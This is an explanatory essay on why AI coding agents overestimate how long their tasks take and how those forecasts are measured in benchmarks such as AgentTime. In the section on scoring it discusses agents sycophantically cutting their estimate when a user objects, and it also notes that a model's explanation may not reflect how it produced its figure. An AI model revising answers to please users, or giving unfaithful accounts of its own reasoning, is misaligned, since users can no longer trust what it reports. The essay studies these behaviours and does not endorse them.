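# Time estimates by AI coding agents, and why they change when a user objects

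## The inflated estimate, the revision, and how an estimate is scored

AI coding agents are programs that do software work. A user describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads the project's files, runs commands and edits code until it judges the job done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Many users ask for a plan before the agent starts, and the plan often includes a schedule. The schedule tends to be too long, sometimes far too long. When the user objects, the agent often replaces it immediately with a much shorter one.

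In the usual complaint, a developer asks Claude Code to plan a new feature. The plan allows three to four days to change the database, a week for the server code, and one to two weeks to connect the user interface, for a total of three to four weeks. The developer types "go", and the agent finishes in eleven minutes. After almost a year of working with the same product, Stark (2026) writes in *Quick Tip* that it "thinks 10 minutes is 8 hours".

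*Implementation timeline accuracy*, a thread on the user forum of Replit, a company whose agent builds applications from a description, includes an example of a user objecting to an estimate. The user laughed at the agent's timeline and told it, "You are an AI developer. Give me a more accurate time assessment." The agent replied that the user was absolutely right, explained that it had been estimating for a human developer, and gave a new estimate in minutes. The user thought this estimate was inflated too, and the agent finished in about half that time. Another user in the thread regularly sees estimates of weeks for work that takes a few hours, and recommends a standing instruction telling the agent not to give time frames. The person who started the thread, about a change affecting some ten fields of an application, later reported that the change had taken perhaps an hour and a half to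 two hours.

These anecdotes show that the behaviour occurs, but they are a skewed sample, because people rarely post about an estimate that came true. None of the posters says when timing started or whether the finished code worked. In the Replit exchange, the agent named its mistake and gave a revised estimate, which was still about twice as long as the work took.

### What an agent's working time consists of

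A language model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness does this. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. There may be hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message for the user without requesting another.

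The model decides when to stop working, so the length of a run depends partly on the agent. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents estimate and control their runtime, reports an early study in which two agents had to rebuild existing programs from the compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code worked for 85 minutes on average and passed 65% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 17.5 minutes and passed 61%. One agent took about five times as long as the other for a slightly better result, so an estimate can only be right or wrong about a particular agent, which here means a particular model in a particular harness.

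Wall-clock time, the time an ordinary clock would show, includes the time an agent spends generating text and running tools. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. A session is a continuing conversation in which the user gives the agent one or more requests in ordinary language. The agent works through each request in steps, each consisting of one call to the model and any tool use that follows from it. The average request took 4.3 minutes, but the median was 38 seconds, and one request in a hundred took 44 minutes or more. Generating text accounted for about 41% of the response time and running tools for about 60%.

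Tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tool calls, so they took up roughly half of the agents' working time. Forecasting an agent's runtime therefore depends largely on predicting whether it will run these slow commands and how often it will have to repeat them.

Over a whole session, 92% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for the human. A user who checks the clock when a feature is finished, as the person who started the Replit thread presumably did, may therefore be counting a lot of time spent reading, typing and taking breaks. The 4.3-minute average from Zhu and colleagues can mislead in the other direction. Half of their requests involved two tool calls or fewer, and many must have been small tasks, so the average doesn't show how long an agent needs for a feature that it estimates will take weeks.

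A task's measured duration also depends on when the clock starts. *AgentCgroup* (2026) breaks down the time for a whole task, including starting the agent and its container, the isolated environment in which it runs. The model's reasoning took 40–45% of the total, tools 13–24% and start-up 31–48%, so a timer that excludes start-up gives a much shorter time for the same run. Experimenters therefore have to specify when timing starts and stops. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko run a timer outside the container from when the agent receives the task until its session ends. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) times single answers from when the request is sent until the response is complete.

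A fair test also needs a run that the forecast has not influenced, because an agent that has just announced "twenty minutes" might work towards that figure or stop because of it. For their main comparison, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ask for the forecast in one session and let the agent do the task in another, with no time limit or requested duration. How long it works under those conditions is its natural runtime. The same agent can take a different route through the same task on another day, so even a sensible forecast can miss by a little.

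### Which way the error runs

People often call this subject over-optimistic estimation, which is confusing. Project managers call a schedule optimistic when the work will take longer than planned. Coding agents typically make the opposite error and finish in a small fraction of the time they estimated, so a project manager would call their estimates pessimistic. A reader who takes "over-optimistic" to mean "overestimated" will understand the reverse. It is safer to call an estimate too long when it exceeds the actual time and too short when it falls below it.

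People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People believe that their current project will go to plan even though they know that similar ones ran late. The best-known measurements come from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when told to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could. The true gap between predicted and actual times is wider, because the averages leave out four students who had still not submitted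 when the records stopped two semesters later. A later paper, *Backward planning*, notes that researchers have since found the same tendency across a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

According to Buehler and colleagues, people who predict their own completion times imagine how the work will unfold and neglect their record of past projects. This optimistic bias disappeared in an experiment that made participants connect that record to the work they were imagining. Observers who predicted another person's completion time made more use of that person's past and gave dates that were too late. The parallel with an agent that said it was estimating for a human developer is loose, but it suggests that whose work the estimator has in mind can change the direction of the error as well as its size.

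The thesis students' predictions were about three weeks too short on average, but they correlated strongly with the actual times (r = 0.77), so students who predicted a later date generally did finish later. Another estimator could be accurate on average but have no idea which tasks will take longer, and a single score will not distinguish these two kinds of error.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the forecast ratio, which is the forecast divided by the actual time. A ratio of 3 means the agent expected the task to take three times as long as it did. For the thesis students, the average prediction divided by the average outcome is about 0.6. To average ratios over many tasks, researchers use the geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root. The ordinary average gives overestimates more weight than equivalent underestimates. For example, if one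 forecast is double the actual time and another is half, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a bias towards long forecasts, while their geometric mean is 1.

Because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the mean ratio, it does not show how large the misses are. An agent whose estimates were ten times too long on half of its tasks and ten times too short on the rest would still have a mean ratio of 1. The deviation avoids this by taking the forecast ratio or its inverse for each task, whichever is larger, and then calculating the geometric mean of those numbers. A perfect score is 1, the lowest possible value. A deviation of 3 means that the forecasts are typically off by a factor of three, in either direction.

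Neither number shows whether the forecasts follow the tasks, getting longer when the work does. For this Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line to the logarithms of the two times:

log T_forecast = a + b log T_actual

with an error term for whatever the line fails to capture. The slope b is the compression exponent. If one task takes ten times as long as another, the fitted forecast rises by a factor of 10 to the power b, which is tenfold for an exponent of 1, about threefold for 0.5, and nothing at all for 0. Values between 0 and 1 squeeze the forecasts into a narrower range than the real times, hence "compression". When b is 1, the intercept a holds the constant factor by which the forecasts run too long or too short.

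Suppose three tasks take 2, 10 and 50 minutes. One agent estimates 15 minutes for every task, and another always estimates three times the actual duration.

| | Always says 15 | Always triples |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 2-minute task | 15 (ratio 7.5) | 6 (ratio 3) |
| Forecast for the 10-minute task | 15 (ratio 1.5) | 30 (ratio 3) |
| Forecast for the 50-minute task | 15 (ratio 0.3) | 150 (ratio 3) |
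| Geometric-mean forecast ratio | 1.5 | 3 |
| Deviation | 3.3 | 3 |
| Compression exponent | 0 | 1 |

The tripling agent is far more useful to a user than the fixed guess, even though the fixed guess looks twice as good on the mean ratio and the two are nearly level on deviation. A user who knows that the agent triples the time can divide by three to get the exact figure. Dividing the fixed guess by its mean ratio of 1.5 gives "10 minutes" for every task and lowers the deviation only to about 2.9, because the guess contains no information about which tasks take longer.

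Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that forecasts can have an exponent of 1 and still be inaccurate, for example if they are always double the actual time. A good ratio is also weak evidence of calibration when the tasks are all of similar length, because a fixed guess near that length will get one too. In their early study, two agents had much the same habitual guess, and one seemed well calibrated only because its runs happened to last about that long.

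These scores make the anecdotes partly comparable. Stark's eight hours for ten minutes is a forecast ratio of 48, and the Replit agent's revised figure has a ratio of about 2. The feature that took eleven minutes is harder to score, because the plan does not specify whether its three weeks are working weeks or calendar weeks, or whose weeks they are. Three forty-hour weeks come to 7,200 minutes, about 650 times the actual time, and three calendar weeks come to 30,240 minutes, about 2,700 times. Errors are far smaller under controlled conditions, where the experimenter asks how long the task will take "you" and requests the answer in seconds or minutes. Garikaparthi found that these estimates were typically four to seven times too long. Some of that gap surely comes from selection, since people post their most ridiculous examples. The question may also contribute, because a request for a project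 plan does not specify who will do the work.

The Replit agent's own explanation was that it had been estimating for a human. That may be true, or it may just be a plausible thing to write after "you're absolutely right". Why the first estimate is wrong and why it changes are separate questions that need different evidence. Researchers can test the first by comparing estimates with natural runtimes, and by varying whose time the question asks about or what the agent can see before it answers. As for the second, the estimate may change because the user's objection adds a relevant fact, or because the agent is simply giving way. Giving way would be a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of its own better-supported answer. A more accurate second estimate isn't enough to tell which happened. When most first estimates are much too long, almost any cut makes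 them more accurate, and an agent that simply halved its estimate at every complaint would keep improving until its estimate was well below the time it needed.

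## How far off agents' forecasts are

### Tasks that take seconds

The simplest way to measure the error is to ask a model how long a task will take, then time it doing the task. Garikaparthi did this with 68 tasks. Twelve involved writing code, from "hello world" to a regular expression engine, eight involved fixing bugs, and the rest involved summarising, reasoning, writing and answering questions. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small models that anyone can download, which ran on local graphics processors.

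The median ratio of forecast to actual time was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. The small models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 for OLMo and 0.78 for Qwen, so the often-quoted finding that models overestimate by four to seven times applies only to the two OpenAI models. The OpenAI models' forecasts also tended to be higher for tasks that took longer. On a logarithmic scale, forecasts and actual times correlated at 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for GPT-4o, compared with −0.03 for OLMo and 0.15 for Qwen.

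OLMo's forecasts were 1.8 times the actual time on tasks labelled easy and 0.4 times the actual time on those labelled very hard. Guessing nearly the same time for every task would produce this pattern, because the guess would be too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. A median ratio of forecast to actual time fairly close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that OLMo forecasts well.

The wording of the question may have inflated some of the ratios. Garikaparthi's prompt gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples of the number and unit required. Numbers in a question can pull estimates towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Many of these tasks took GPT-4o and GPT-5 less than ten seconds, so a model that copied the smaller example for a five-second task would have a ratio of 6.

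The ratio also depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. Garikaparthi ran all 68 tasks at four levels of GPT-5's reasoning setting, and the median ratio was 7.8 at minimal, 8.9 at low, 6.1 at medium and 3.8 at high. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runs rather than better forecasts. More reasoning increases the actual time, which brings it closer to an estimate that was already too long.

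Garikaparthi also tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on six tasks closer to an agent's usual work. Each model ran in a simple loop with a command line, Python and a text editor.

| Task | GPT-5: time taken | GPT-5: forecast ratio | GPT-4o: time taken | GPT-4o: forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 s | 6.8 | 8 s | 11 |
| Debug a project with several files | 44 s | 9.5 | 12 s | 15 |
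| Run a data analysis | 41 s | 5.9 | 616 s | 0.4 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 s | 8.0 | 615 s | 0.8 |
| Refactor old code | 67 s | 7.1 | 609 s | 0.5 |
| Write a test suite | 57 s | 26 | 611 s | 2.0 |

Garikaparthi summarizes these as five- to tenfold errors, which fits five of GPT-5's six tasks and none of GPT-4o's. Multiplying the ratios by the actual times shows that GPT-5 expected to need 4 to 25 minutes for tasks that took it about one minute. GPT-4o's forecasts were similar, at 1.5 to 20 minutes.

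GPT-5 completed all six tasks, while GPT-4o completed only two. Four of GPT-4o's runs each lasted a little over ten minutes, almost exactly the same time, which looks like a time limit ending runs that had got stuck. Its ratios below 1 are therefore poor evidence that it underestimates how long its work will take. The experiment covered only six tasks and two models that OpenAI has since replaced, so it mostly shows that giving a model tools does not eliminate the overestimate.

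### 222 tasks in the agents' own harnesses

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran the largest test so far, AgentTime, with much newer models and the harnesses that people use in practice. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks. Counted narrowly, 52 are programming or command-line jobs, such as fixing a real code base, rebuilding a program or optimising an algorithm. Another 52 are difficult exam questions with no project attached. The rest include operating desktop applications, researching on the web, editing slides, reproducing the results of published papers and training small language models. The tasks can take an agent anywhere from less than a minute to many hours.

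The researchers tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at their maximum reasoning effort. They asked each agent "How long will it take you to complete this task", followed by the task's text and an instruction to answer in minutes. They compared each answer with the agent's natural runtime, which they timed in a separate session.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
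|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median natural runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Geometric-mean forecast ratio | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Deviation | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Compression exponent (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) |

All three agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take, but by much less than the anecdotes suggest. Each agent's median forecast is 15 minutes. Sol's forecasts are the furthest off, largely because it finishes sooner than the others.

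A mean ratio of 1.3 next to a deviation of 2.6 means that Fable's errors run in both directions and partly cancel out. The published averages are enough to work out how large the errors are on each side. If R is the geometric-mean ratio, D the deviation and p the share of forecasts that were too long, then

typical factor when too long = (D × R)^(1 / 2p)

typical factor when too short = (D / R)^(1 / 2(1 − p))

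Fable's forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 2.6, whether they are too long or too short, and Astra's by a factor of about 2.9. These two agents' forecasts are too long on average only because they overestimate more often than they underestimate. When Sol overestimates, its forecasts are typically 4.3 times too long, and when it underestimates, they are too short by a factor of about 2. These figures are rough because the inputs are rounded.

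A user can remove the bias in Sol's forecasts by dividing them by three, because Sol's exponent is close to 1, which means that it overestimates by a fairly steady factor. If its errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, this correction would reduce its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.5, roughly level with the other two. Dividing Fable's forecasts by 1.3 would help very little. All three would still typically miss by a factor of two and a half to three, because their errors vary from one forecast to the next and no fixed multiplier can correct that.

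Some of that scatter comes from variation in the agents' run times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not repeat runs to measure how much an agent's time on one task varies, so a reasonable forecast may have been compared with an unusually quick or slow run. This noise also flattens the fitted line a little, so the true exponents may be slightly higher than the published ones. The same work also takes longer when the provider's servers generate text more slowly, which adds to the uncertainty.

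The answer format probably lengthened some forecasts for the shortest tasks. An agent asked for a number of minutes is likely to give a whole number, and if it says "1" for a question it answers in twenty seconds, its forecast ratio is 3. Fable answered zero twice, possibly because it rounded down. Scores based on ratios cannot use a forecast of zero. Fable also gave no number for six tasks. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because Garikaparthi asked for seconds and found larger errors.

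### A habitual guess of an hour and a half

Exponents near 1 suggest that agents can tell a long task from a short one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had found almost the opposite in an early study, which used program-rebuilding tasks from the ProgramBench benchmark. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to give a time estimate in whole minutes on the first line of their output, then do the task in the same session.

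Both agents guessed about an hour and a half for most programs. Opus averaged 99 minutes and GPT-5.5 averaged 72. The fitted exponents were 0.24 and 0.19, so when one program took ten times as long as another, its fitted forecast was only 1.7 times as long for Opus and 1.5 times as long for GPT-5.5.

Opus gave nearly the same forecast for almost everything, and its average runtime of 85 minutes happened to be close to that figure. It therefore looked well calibrated on the usual measures. Its average forecast was 1.16 times its average runtime, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual runtime. For GPT-5.5, the ratio was 4.1, and only 1% of forecasts were that close. GPT-5.5's average forecast would have been about as accurate for Opus's runs as Opus's own average forecast was.

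The coincidence does not hold for individual runs. Opus's runs ranged from 10 to 177 minutes, so a guess of 90 minutes is nine times the length of the shortest run and about half that of the longest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Opus's forecasts for its runs of less than 25 minutes were as inflated as GPT-5.5's on the same tasks.

The agents made their forecasts in the same session as the work, so Opus may have kept working partly because it had forecast an hour and a half. GPT-5.5, however, usually stopped long before the time it had forecast.

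Forecasts are nearly flat on ProgramBench but nearly proportional to actual times across AgentTime. The two tests used different generations of models and different procedures, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the range of tasks may matter more. An agent that forecast one minute for every exam question and ninety minutes for every program to rebuild could have an exponent near 1 across a suite containing both, because its forecasts would follow the actual times closely. Within either group its exponent would be 0, because every forecast would be the same. The published exponents pool all 18 benchmarks, so they are compatible with agents that recognise the kind of task but are much worse at judging how long a particular one will take. For a developer whose requests are mostly of one kind, the ProgramBench result may be the better guide.

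### What more information does to the forecast

An agent might forecast better if it could look at the work first, since a short task description leaves out a lot. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on ProgramBench with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this time with the forecast and the work in separate sessions. The agents forecast from the task's text alone, from the text and the program's documentation, or from both plus a sandbox with tools, where they could try things out before answering. Each agent made three forecasts per task.

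The extra information did not consistently make either agent more accurate. It systematically lengthened Sol's forecasts, which already tended to be too long.

The reason may be that Sol often stopped after about thirty minutes on these programs, almost regardless of how complex the program was, whereas Opus 5 had a median of 93 minutes and varied more with the task. (Opus 5 also scored higher, 96.8% against 82.0%.) If an agent stops at around half an hour whatever the program, details of the program barely help predict its runtime, and "thirty minutes" would be a good estimate every time. Reading the documentation reveals features that the agent will have to rebuild, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but the run does not get longer to match. Sol lacked information about when it would stop. This is an inference from the two findings, and no experiment has tested it directly.

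*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 blog post from the same project, reports a result that fits the same account. Forecasts hardly changed when the researchers moved a model between Claude Code and Codex, and Fable's estimates on ProgramBench stayed within 20% of each other. But the work did change, with GPT-5.6 taking about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. A model that took its harness into account should give different forecasts in each.

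### Why the August figures were larger

The forecast errors in the blog post are much larger than those in the October paper, and people quote both. In August, the researchers compared forecasts with runtimes in 470 sessions on an early version of AgentTime, then repeated the comparison for only the successful runs, those that scored at least 95%.

| Average forecast ratio | August, all runs | August, successful runs | October |
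|---|---|---|---|
| Fable (version 5 in August, 5.1 in October) | 3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 9.9 | about 3 |

The increase from 7 to 9.9 comes from filtering for successful runs, which kept 260 of the 470 sessions. In the August data, forecasts were worst on short tasks and came close to the actual time only on tasks lasting hours. Agents presumably fail more often on long, hard tasks, so the filter probably discards many of the forecasts that were nearly right.

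October's figures include failed runs, so the fair comparison is with the unfiltered August column. Sol's figure still fell from 7 to about 3. A new model version may explain part of the change for Fable, but not for Sol, which was the same model both times.

The final suite has a smaller share of exam questions than the early one, but this change alone is far too small to explain why Sol's geometric mean fell from 7 to 3. Exam questions from two benchmarks made up 78 of the 235 tasks in the early suite and make up 52 of the 222 in the final one. Having fewer very short tasks should reduce errors, but to produce the whole drop, Sol's ratio on exam questions would have to be several thousand times its ratio on everything else.

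The rest of the drop would have to come from other differences. The researchers also changed the selection of tasks within the remaining benchmarks, for example by tripling the number from AppWorld, a set of errands in simulated phone and web applications. They also timed new runs for the October paper. If the servers were slower, the runs would take longer and the ratios would shrink even if every forecast stayed the same. Nobody has separated these causes. October's numbers deserve more weight because they come from the finished suite and a fuller account of the method, but Sol's threefold average error depends on that suite and those servers as well as on Sol.

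### From fifteen minutes to four weeks

Users' anecdotes describe much larger gaps than even the August figures. *coding agents sense of time*, a blog post, reports that estimated and actual times differ by a factor of 10 to 1,000. One of its examples comes from the writer Eivind Kjosbakken, whose agent estimated three to four weeks for a new chatbot feature and finished it within a day. The estimate was 15 to 20 times the actual time, assuming five working days a week.

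The length of the jobs does not explain the difference. The feature in the usual complaint took eleven minutes, and the median AgentTime task takes an agent between 6 and 13 minutes. An agent's typical estimate for work of about that length is a quarter of an hour when it is asked directly, but apparently several weeks when it is writing a project plan.

Adding up many parts does not explain why a plan's total is so far off. If the estimate for every phase is three times too long, so is the total, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Either something about the plan makes the individual estimates worse, or the anecdotes are simply the most extreme cases.

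The experiments differ from the anecdotes in several ways. The experimenters ask for a forecast, while the agent in the anecdotes often volunteers a schedule. The experimenters also ask for an answer in minutes, which may make the agent less likely to think in weeks. Their question specifies "you", and separate experiments show that forecasts change a good deal depending on whose time is being estimated. Agents have also seen many project plans, which usually divide the work into phases that last days or weeks.

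No published study appears to have measured how accurate these unprompted schedules are. Such a study would need to collect plans from ordinary sessions, including those with schedules that proved reasonable, and compare each schedule with the agent's working time from the user's approval to code that passes its tests. Session logs like those Zhu and colleagues gathered already record when each step began and ended. An experimenter could also give the same agent the same feature twice, asking for a plan one time and using AgentTime's question the other, to see whether the estimate changes from weeks to minutes.

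## The view that agents quote human working time

Many users think the weeks in an agent's plan are the time a human developer would need. On this view, the estimate is roughly right for a programmer, and the agent applies it to its own work. The Replit agent gave the same explanation when its user objected.

### Schedules in the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a huge amount of text, and nearly everything in that text about how long software work takes describes people. Sprint plans list what a team hopes to finish in a fixed period, often two weeks. Tickets, which teams use to track bugs and features, often include an estimate and sometimes the hours a developer logged. In postmortems, teams explain why a project ran late. For decades people did all of this work, so "3–4 days" was a good guess at what came after a line about changing the database. A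 model that writes a plan in the same style will also estimate in days, even when a machine is about to do the work.

This would explain why the agent estimated in phases and weeks, as well as why the estimate was so far off. Those units suit people, who sleep, go to meetings and hand work to one another. Three weeks for the eleven-minute feature looks like an estimate of a person's working time, since an agent that had only misjudged its own speed could as easily have said forty minutes.

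A model that copied human schedules would presumably copy the planning fallacy too, but that would barely matter here. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, whereas the agent's estimate of three weeks was more than 600 times the actual time.

### An exchange rate that keeps moving

An agent that starts from a human working time has to convert it into its own, and text about earlier agents is a poor guide to the conversion rate because agents' abilities are growing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks these abilities with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the longest time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are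 improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

If the length of the tasks agents can manage doubles every seven months, it grows a little over threefold in a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold. At the faster pace, a model whose training text is a year old was trained on descriptions of agents that could manage tasks only a tenth as long as today's agents can.

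But the horizon measures how long a task an agent can manage, not how quickly it works. An agent with a 27-hour horizon might take one hour or ten to finish a task that takes a human 27 hours, so a longer horizon doesn't show what to divide the human figure by. The right divisor also differs between agents of the same period, since Opus 4.8 took about five times as long as GPT-5.5 to rebuild programs. METR's figures therefore support the claim that descriptions of what agents can do go out of date within months, but they don't show how fast the divisor is changing.

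The human side of the rate is also uncertain. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who do its tasks average about five years of relevant experience but know little about the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code would often be faster. In the January 2026 version of the task set, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

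ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that had to learn the conversion from such figures would therefore face a large uncertainty.

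### What models know about human task times

Agents can quote human working time only if they have some idea of what it is. The most direct check is in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tickets from open-source projects, then compared its time estimates with the working time developers had recorded.

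On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates correlated with the recorded times at 0.46. The developers' own estimates reached 0.67, but the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained on that scale, which was about a fifth for Claude and a little under half for the developers. They were closer at ranking the tickets from short to long, with rank correlations of 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Giving Claude ten worked examples with their true times barely changed its results, raising the logarithmic correlation to 0.48 and lowering the rank correlation to 0.39.

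Claude's estimates were also too long for short tickets and too short for long ones, and they tended to be too high overall. Its estimate of how long a human would take to build a small feature is therefore probably too high. An agent that quoted that estimate for its own work would be using a human's time instead of its own, and overestimating the human's time as well.

The tickets came from public projects, so Claude may have read some of them in training. This makes the result weaker evidence that Claude can judge unfamiliar work, but it does not weaken the training-text explanation, which holds that the figures come from this kind of document.

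Models can also predict story points, a less literal measure of human effort that many teams use to rate tickets. Story points have no unit and mean something only within one project. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tickets from 16 projects. In one project, developers gave 13 points to a new way of displaying a task board and 3 to fixing a link that failed to select the right item. Without seeing any examples from a project, the models predicted its points better than specialised neural networks trained on 80% of that project's data. The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, so a model could do well by putting the tickets in the right order even if all its numbers were too high.

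In February 2026, METR tested estimates made after the work was finished. GPT-5 read summaries of Claude Code sessions, including the code changes, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR compared these estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members supplied 26 for their own sessions, and a fifth person supplied eight based on the resulting code changes and tickets. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human figures, and were usually longer.

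Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on 7,524 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how many hours an engineer would have needed to make each change by hand. The models agreed almost perfectly on which changes were bigger, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI had no data on how long the work would have taken a person.

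| | What the estimator saw | Compared with | Sample | Correlation (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, in Anthropic's test | The ticket and the whole project | Recorded working time | 1,000 tickets | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Anthropic's test | Title and description | Recorded working time | 1,000 tickets | 0.46 |
| GPT-5, in METR's test | Summary of the finished session | Human estimates | 34 estimates | 0.83 |
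| Three models, in Epoch AI's study | The finished code change | One another | 7,524 pull requests | 0.95–0.98 |

The models' estimates correlate least with measured time, more with people's guesses, and most with other models' estimates. METR points out that GPT-5's correlation of 0.83 is higher than the developers' 0.67, but GPT-5 saw the finished work, and its estimates were compared with other people's guesses. Agreement between models from three companies is even weaker evidence, because models trained on much the same text could share the same mistakes. Anthropic's 0.46 is the best guide to how well a model can estimate time before work starts, which is when an agent writes its plan.

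Together, these studies suggest that models are better at ranking tasks by human effort than at estimating how many hours they would take a person. Researchers who want estimates in hours sometimes give the model a scale. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reference points across the expected range of difficulty before asking how long a human expert would take.

### Asking whose time it is

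Models could have learned all this and still not use it when they forecast their own work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in a preliminary study with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked how long a task would take, changing only whether the worker was "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". If the models quoted human time regardless of the worker named, all three answers would be about the same.

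Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models' estimates for themselves were slightly shorter than those for "a frontier AI agent", so they evidently grouped themselves with AI agents rather than humans.

The difference is much too large to come from wording alone. Replacing "complete" with "finish", which should change nothing, moved Fable's estimates by 11% and Sol's by 7%. Calling the human "a human expert" moved them by about 3%. Anthropic found human-time estimates similarly stable when it reworded its own question for 1,800 conversations: estimates from the different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93.

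The widest gap was for LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable estimated that rebuilding it would take 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human. Sol estimated 240 and 250,000. The human figures are about 4,000 hours, or two years of forty-hour weeks. When the question specified a human, the models occasionally named the person who had originally done the task. This is the clearest sign that some of their human figures draw on training text about the history of software.

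The discount the models apply to human time varies with the task. They estimated no speed advantage over a person on short tasks and roughly a tenfold advantage on long ones. On OSWorld, a set of tasks that require operating a desktop computer through its windows and menus, they estimated that the human would be faster. An agent that had learned only that it is faster than people would be unlikely to make that exception.

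When the question names the worker, the two models give different answers for different workers. The experiment therefore rules out the simplest version of the human-time view, at least for direct questions to these models. The experiment doesn't show that either answer is right, because nobody timed skilled humans on the same tasks.

### A human figure scaled down too little

A weaker version of the view could still be true. An agent might use the human figure as an anchor and reduce it to account for its own greater speed, but not by enough. The forecast would then be too long even though the agent had correctly interpreted the question as being about its own time.

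The published averages give a rough idea of how large the reduction would have to be. Multiplying the August forecast ratios, 3 for Fable 5 and 7 for Sol, by the gaps from the referent experiment gives

human figure / actual time = (human figure / own forecast) × (own forecast / actual time)

which is about 4 × 3 = 12 for Fable and 3 × 7 = 21 for Sol. On these numbers, Fable should have divided its human figures by 12 but gave forecasts only 4 times shorter. Sol should have divided by 21 and gave forecasts 3 times shorter. With October's lower error for Sol, the required divisor falls to about 9, which is still three times the discount it made. The calculation assumes that the two studies used similar tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

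The way the errors vary with task length also fits this view. In August, forecasts were least accurate on short tasks, where they included no discount from human time, and most accurate on long tasks, where the discount was largest. But rounding to whole minutes could also produce some of this pattern, because it hides any difference in speed between a person and an agent when both can finish in under a minute.

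The arithmetic also doesn't show that the models calculate this way. A forecast can be three times too long and a third of the human figure even if the model didn't derive it from the human figure. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to explain estimates of their own working time, the models listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. They may estimate from the steps directly, or they may estimate how long each step would take a person. A model's explanation also may not accurately describe how it produced the number.

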